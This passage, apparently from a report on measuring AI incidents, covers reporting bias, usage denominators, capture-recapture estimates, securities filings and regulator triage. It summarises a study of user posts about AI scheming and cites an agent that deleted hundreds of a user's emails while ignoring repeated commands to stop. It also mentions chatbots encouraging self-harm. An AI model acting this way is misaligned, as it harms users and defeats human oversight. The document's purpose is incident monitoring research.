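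Public collections have the same bias. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, takes more records from one research site than from any other source, and vendors that disclose more appear in it more often. It warns that its counts cannot show how common incidents are or how risky a vendor is.

Trends can mislead in the same way. In this invented example, a new reporting law raises the capture rate in the second year, and a legal protection for companies that report lapses in the third:

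| Year | Incidents | Capture rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 2 | 800 | 25% | 200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 15% | 180 |

Incidents fall in the second year while reports double, and incidents rise by half in the third while reports drop. A trend in reports matches the trend in incidents only if the capture rate stays the same. Seeded test events could help regulators estimate that rate. If 10% of them reached the regulator in one year and 25% in the next, the regulator would know that better reporting could explain most of the increase in reports, at least for incidents similar to the seeded ones.

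### Why counts need a measure of use

A company with more customers will usually have more incidents, even if its product is safer. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, therefore separate three things that a raw count mixes together: how readily people notice and report harm, how much people use the system (exposure), and how often each use causes harm. If $E$ is exposure and $h$ is the rate of harm per use,

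$$R = E \times h \times C$$

Suppose firm A's 100 incidents happened in one million conversations and firm B's 200 in ten million. Firm A then has 100 incidents per million conversations and firm B has 20. Firm B has more incidents in total, but a conversation with its product is one-fifth as likely to lead to one. A regulator deciding where to send inspectors might care more about the total, while a customer choosing a product would care more about the rate.

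For vehicles, exposure is easy to measure. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that regulators can obtain miles driven, number of vehicles and hours of automated driving, and can compare companies by crashes per million miles. But crash counts can also be faulty, as Tesla's late reports show, and mileage data can't correct them.

General-purpose AI has no standard measure of use comparable to miles driven for vehicles. For deepfakes, one could count the files people generate, the people who see them, or the situations in which the files could do harm, but no registry tracks any of these. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

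Even when data exist, the choice of unit can change the incident rate. For healthcare, Santoro considers counting every model output, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or every patient visit with an active AI system. If a hospital has 20 harmful events, one million outputs, 50,000 such decisions and 10,000 such visits, its rate per thousand is 0.02, 0.4 or 2, respectively. Agent hours have a similar flaw, because an agent that does the same work with the same mistakes in half the time has twice as many incidents per hour.

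Usage logs could supply much of the missing data, since even a log that doesn't identify incidents can be used to count runs, conversations or emails. The insurer could report its incidents together with the number of emails its agents sent each month. Emails sent would be a better measure than hours for the approval rule, because each email is one opportunity to break the rule.

Without such figures, analysts have to build estimates from partial sources. Mengesha and colleagues built one for US users who talked to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Their main source was OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They combined this with the company's figures on how its models responded and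 with estimates of how many people used chatbots.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching records in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | About 10 times |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
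| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

According to the estimates, more people received harmful responses from chatbots, but each conversation was safer. Someone who looked only at the databases would have concluded that chatbots were becoming far more dangerous. Most of the increase in the OECD's monitor came from duplicates and general articles. After Mengesha and colleagues removed these, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

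The estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, although OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the period. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put only a 59% probability on their conclusion that use grew while harm per conversation fell. They put a 10% probability on harm per conversation having risen, and 32% on the data being too weak to tell.

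### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

When two lists of incidents overlap, regulators can use capture-recapture to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and check what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose a public database lists 60 incidents from one year, companies reported 40 to the regulator, and 12 appear in both lists. The database contains 12 of the 40 reported incidents, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, its 60 entries imply a total of 200:

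$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \, n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 40}{12} = 200$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the overlap. Together the lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, which leaves 112 that neither contains.

The estimate relies on four assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same period and place and use the same definition of an incident.
- Every entry describes a real incident, and the regulator correctly recognizes which entries match.
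- An incident's presence in one list does not change its chance of being in the other.
- In at least one of the lists, every incident has the same chance of appearing.

The first two conditions are already hard to meet with public databases. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository, which accepts controversies as well as incidents. The two also store different data fields, which makes it harder to match their records. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that some patterns of incidents are structurally ambiguous, and that uncertainty about causes and the extent of harm is unavoidable. If the regulator misses two of the 12 matches, its estimate rises from 200 to 240.

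A small overlap also makes the estimate sensitive to chance. Even if all four assumptions hold, the usual approximation gives a 95% range of about 115 to 285 around the estimate of 200.

The last two assumptions are the least realistic, because a newspaper article can both put an incident in the database and prompt the company to report it. Suppose 300 incidents occurred and the press covered 100 of them. The database includes 50% of the covered incidents, and companies report 30% of them. For the other 200, both rates are 5%.

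| | True number | In the database | Reported by companies | In both, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the press | 100 | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| Not covered | 200 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 300 | 60 | 40 | 15.5 |

The lists are as long as before, but they overlap more, so the estimate falls to 60 × 40 / 15.5, or about 155, which is about half the true number.

Estimating each group separately would fix this in principle. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) divides incidents into groups and notes which of several reporting systems recorded each one. In the example, the separate estimates would be 100 and 200, which add up to the right total. But the estimate of 200 requires an overlap of half an incident, and a real overlap must be a whole number. If no uncovered incident appeared in both lists, the regulator would have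 no estimate for that group. If one did, the regulator would estimate 100 instead of 200.

No grouping helps with incidents that are hidden from both lists. If agents sent another 300 emails to the wrong people and nobody noticed, the lists and their overlap would stay the same, and the estimate would leave out all 300. The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap shrinks if companies don't bother to report incidents that are already in the news.

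There seem to be no published capture-recapture estimates for AI incidents. Comparing two public databases would be the easiest way to make one but probably the least useful. Both draw on the same news coverage, so the result would be closer to the number of newsworthy incidents than to the number of all incidents. Confidential company reports and the records of an outside service such as urlquery.net would make a better pair, if somebody could match entries that describe the same event.

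### What US securities filings reveal

Listed companies in the United States must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements, so their filings might be a good source on AI incidents. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) started with 1,389 incidents dated between 2019 and 2026 in the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies. It then searched the companies' annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

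| Strongest disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description that identifies the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit or other legal consequence of the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only seven incidents were identifiable, even when their legal consequences are counted. The general language was often only loosely relevant, and it matched both the technology and the harm for just 84 of the 278 incidents. The seven mostly involved large financial effects and legal proceedings, including losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' Cruise.

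Chincholikar and Chawla checked their search by reading every relevant filing for 40 of the other 300 incidents and found no missed disclosures. By the same calculation used for the seeded test events, this result is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 7%.

The sample consists of incidents publicized enough to enter a database built from media reports. Chincholikar and Chawla also excluded 398 incidents with no identifiable organisation, 400 whose organisation they could not confidently match to a company, and 243 at private companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 that remained. The study therefore shows that someone relying on the filings would have learned of very few of the incidents that were already public. It can't show what share of all AI incidents companies disclose, because nobody knows how many stayed out of the news.

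The study also does not show that any company broke the law, since an incident can seriously harm one person without mattering to investors in a company the size of Alphabet.

Regulators cannot use the 307 database incidents and the seven also found in the filings to make a capture-recapture estimate of the total, because Chincholikar and Chawla did not count the incidents that appear only in the filings. With a guess of 14 incidents in the filings overall, the formula would give 307 × 14 / 7 = 614.

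Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues reached a similar figure in a larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (November 2026). They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and compared 1,901 of them with company filings from before and after each incident. The companies had reported 33 themselves, or 1.7%. Both studies draw on the AI Incident Database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Allmendinger and colleagues also excluded private companies such as OpenAI, which they note is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

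The filings included at least a warning about the type of risk involved for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. A regulator that treated the filings as a sample of AI risks would therefore misjudge the proportions of different risks as well as their total number.

The share of incidents without a matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The number of these incidents stayed at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter, but the number with a matching warning grew as companies began to mention more kinds of AI risk. A regulator also can't tell from a general warning whether anything has happened.

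### Incidents that users post online

Users sometimes publish what companies and journalists do not. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what a system's developers or users intend. They also included related behaviour, such as disobeying an instruction openly. Their method had four stages:

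1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting scheming or alarm, and that contained an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A fast, cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read these posts, including any screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
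4. They merged posts about the same event and were left with 698 incidents.

In one incident, which resembles the insurer's, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages and ignored repeated commands to stop. Most of the harm in the collection was minor or reversible. The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the 698 incidents, probably because news outlets rarely report harm as minor as a deleted folder.

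On 52 test posts, Opus 4.6's scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But 516 of the 698 incidents received a 5, the lowest score that counted, and none received a 9. Even if the model wrongly gave a 5 to only one irrelevant post in 500, those mistakes would account for about 365 of the 895 posts. Users can also fake screenshots or leave out the instructions that led to the behaviour.

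The number of incidents grew by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first filter grew by a factor of 1.7. False alarms at a constant rate would have grown about as much as the posts, so they can't explain most of the rise.

The rise in the count could still be due to more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in how models tend to behave, or changes in what users report, all of which Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention. If people used agents three times as much and became 1.6 times as likely to post good evidence, the count would rise almost fivefold without agents misbehaving any more often per use. The study didn't measure use, so it can't separate these causes.

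The posts are also a skewed sample. X attracts many people who work in technology, and employees often can't publish what happens at work. The insurer's staff, for example, would be unlikely to post a screenshot of a customer's medical notes. The method is therefore much better at showing that a behaviour occurs outside laboratories than at showing how common it is. Its main value to a regulator may be early warning, since posts can appear months before a company's report.

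### How a regulator's priorities change what it learns

A regulator that can't handle every report has to choose which ones to handle, and its choices can influence which reports it receives later. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates this. Each month a supervisor receives an average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and five from experts, but it can handle only about half of the workload.

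In the simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, every report has a cost, a potential damage $d$, and a score $a$ between 0 and 1 for how easily people could encounter or exploit the problem. The units of damage and cost are arbitrary. A report's priority is $\log(1 + a \times d)$. Cebrian and colleagues ran each of four policies 100 times over 15 simulated months and used the first three months to set the supervisor's capacity.

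| Policy | Reports the supervisor handles | Average potential damage | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-prioritised | Those that arrive first | 181 | 8.6 |
| Random | A random selection | 205 | 8.2 |
| Priority-based | Those with the highest priority | 559 | 11.2 |
| Diversity-prioritised | High priority, spread across types of risk | 458 | 9.7 |

The reports handled under the priority-based policy involved about three times as much potential damage as those handled under the non-prioritised one. They also took more capacity to process, so the supervisor could handle only about three-quarters as many. A larger share of the reports came from experts and a smaller share from users. The diversity-prioritised policy had wider coverage but a smaller gain in potential damage addressed.

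In a further simulation, people reported more if the supervisor handled a large share of their group's reports, and less if it did not. Experts then reported more and ordinary users less. Security risks declined, while problems with content moderation and user experience returned. A regulator that looked only at the reports it received might mistake the drop in users' reports for an improvement, when users were reporting a smaller share of the problems.

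Much of this follows from Cebrian and colleagues' assumptions. They gave experts' reports five times the damage scale of users' reports, with more extreme cases, so any policy that prioritises reports by damage will favour experts. They assumed that experts never report problems with privacy, misinformation or bias. If users' reports were just as serious, the priority rule would probably favour users, whose reports describe problems that are easier to encounter. They also assumed, rather than measured, the effect on people's willingness to report.

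They also applied two of the policies to 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content. This adds limited evidence, because they calculated the damage and cost of each conversation from automated toxicity scores. The conversations were not reports to a supervisor, so they can't show whether people stop reporting when nobody responds.

Checking a random sample of minor reports helps against operators that bury serious incidents, and it can also help a regulator estimate how many serious reports it is passing over. Suppose the regulator handles the 20 most urgent reports in a month and randomly picks ten of the other 100 to check. If two of the ten turn out to be serious, its best estimate is that 20 of the 100 are. With a sample that small, the true number could be anywhere from about three to 55, so the regulator would need to combine several months of samples before relying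 on the estimate.
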